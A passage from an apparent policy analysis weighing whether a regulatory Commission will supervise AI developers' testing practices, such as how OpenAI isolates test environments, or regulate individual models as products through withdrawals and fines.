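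That is a serious weakness if the aim is to remove a dangerous product, but it matters less for changing how a company tests its models, because by then the company will be testing much stronger ones.

The Commission's first decisions will show whether it aims to supervise companies or regulate products. If it accepted binding commitments about how OpenAI isolates its test environments, it would be supervising the company much as a bank supervisor does when it demands better internal controls. An order to restrict or withdraw a single model would be ordinary product surveillance, and a fine for a missing training summary would be the same thing on a smaller scale. A fine for poor risk assessment during research would go further than either approach, because the Commission would be judging a laboratory's conduct before there was a product to inspect.

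The Commission could also decide not to open proceedings. The procedural rules require a formal decision only to close a case it has opened, so the companies might then never learn whether it thinks the Act covers their tests.
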